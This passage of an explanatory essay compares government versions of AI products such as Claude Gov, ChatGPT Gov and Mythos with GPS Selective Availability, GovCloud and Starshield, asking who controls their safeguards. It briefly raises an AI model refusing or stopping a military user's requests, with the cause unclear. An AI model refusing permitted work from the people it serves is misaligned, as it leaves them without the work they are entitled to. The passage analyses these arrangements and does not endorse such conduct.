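Amazon owns and runs GovCloud. Even Cloud.gov, the US government's own platform for its agencies' applications, runs on GovCloud, according to *Cloud.gov Infrastructure*. An agency can therefore use a government service and still depend on a private company.

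Amazon's GovCloud has two regions, in the eastern and western United States, so a customer that has prepared for it can switch to the other if one fails. Separate login systems should also keep a failure in Amazon's ordinary service from locking government users out, though a flaw in software that GovCloud and the ordinary service share could still affect both. An agency whose rules let only US citizens handle its data can't simply move to an ordinary region during an emergency.

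| | GPS until May 2000 | GPS today | Government cloud | Starshield's communications service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version carries the restriction? | Civilian: deliberate errors | Neither, for accuracy; only the military can use the encrypted signals | Government: limits on users and staff | Civilian: no offensive use. In October 2026, the military version had a speed cap |
| Who owns the system? | US government | US government | Amazon | SpaceX |
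| What if the military version fails? | Civilian signal may still work, less accurately | Civilian signal may still work, but is easier to jam | Second government region, if the customer has prepared | Starlink may fail with it |

### Where the AI products fit

Sorting AI products by these precedents takes judgement, and secrecy makes some products hard to place. On the public evidence, the isolated GPT-4, ChatGPT Gov, Gemini for Government and ChatGPT Mil all resemble government clouds. Their developers have put a civilian model in a separate environment for government users without announcing any change in what it refuses. Grok for Government on GenAI.mil probably belongs with them, despite its Starshield name.

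Mythos most resembles GPS before 2000, because classifiers limit its public counterpart, Fable. Approved users get more of the full capability, as military users did when their receivers subtracted the deliberate errors in the GPS signal. Anthropic can loosen the classifiers for everyone if it finds a more precise safeguard, just as Clinton ended Selective Availability, the policy of adding those errors, once the Pentagon could jam GPS locally.

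The best match for Starshield is OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks. OpenAI still runs some of the safeguards, much as SpaceX runs the network. A Pentagon commander whose requests suddenly stopped working would wonder, much as the Ukrainian drone crews did, whether the cause was a fault, a company decision or a government order.

Claude Gov doesn't closely resemble any of these. A cloud region doesn't change how a product behaves, and SpaceX has never handed over the satellites behind Starshield's communications service, whereas Anthropic handed over its model. Wildeford's comparison with an aircraft maker fits better, except that Claude Gov can refuse requests, which a warplane can't do. Open-weight models such as Defense Llama are even further from Starshield, because the original developer can't operate them or take them back.

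Claude Gov also had no easy fallback. When the military GPS receivers failed in 2010, a soldier could still have used a civilian one. But an analyst who loses a model on a classified network can't paste secret reports into the public version, even if that version has nearly the same weights and still works.
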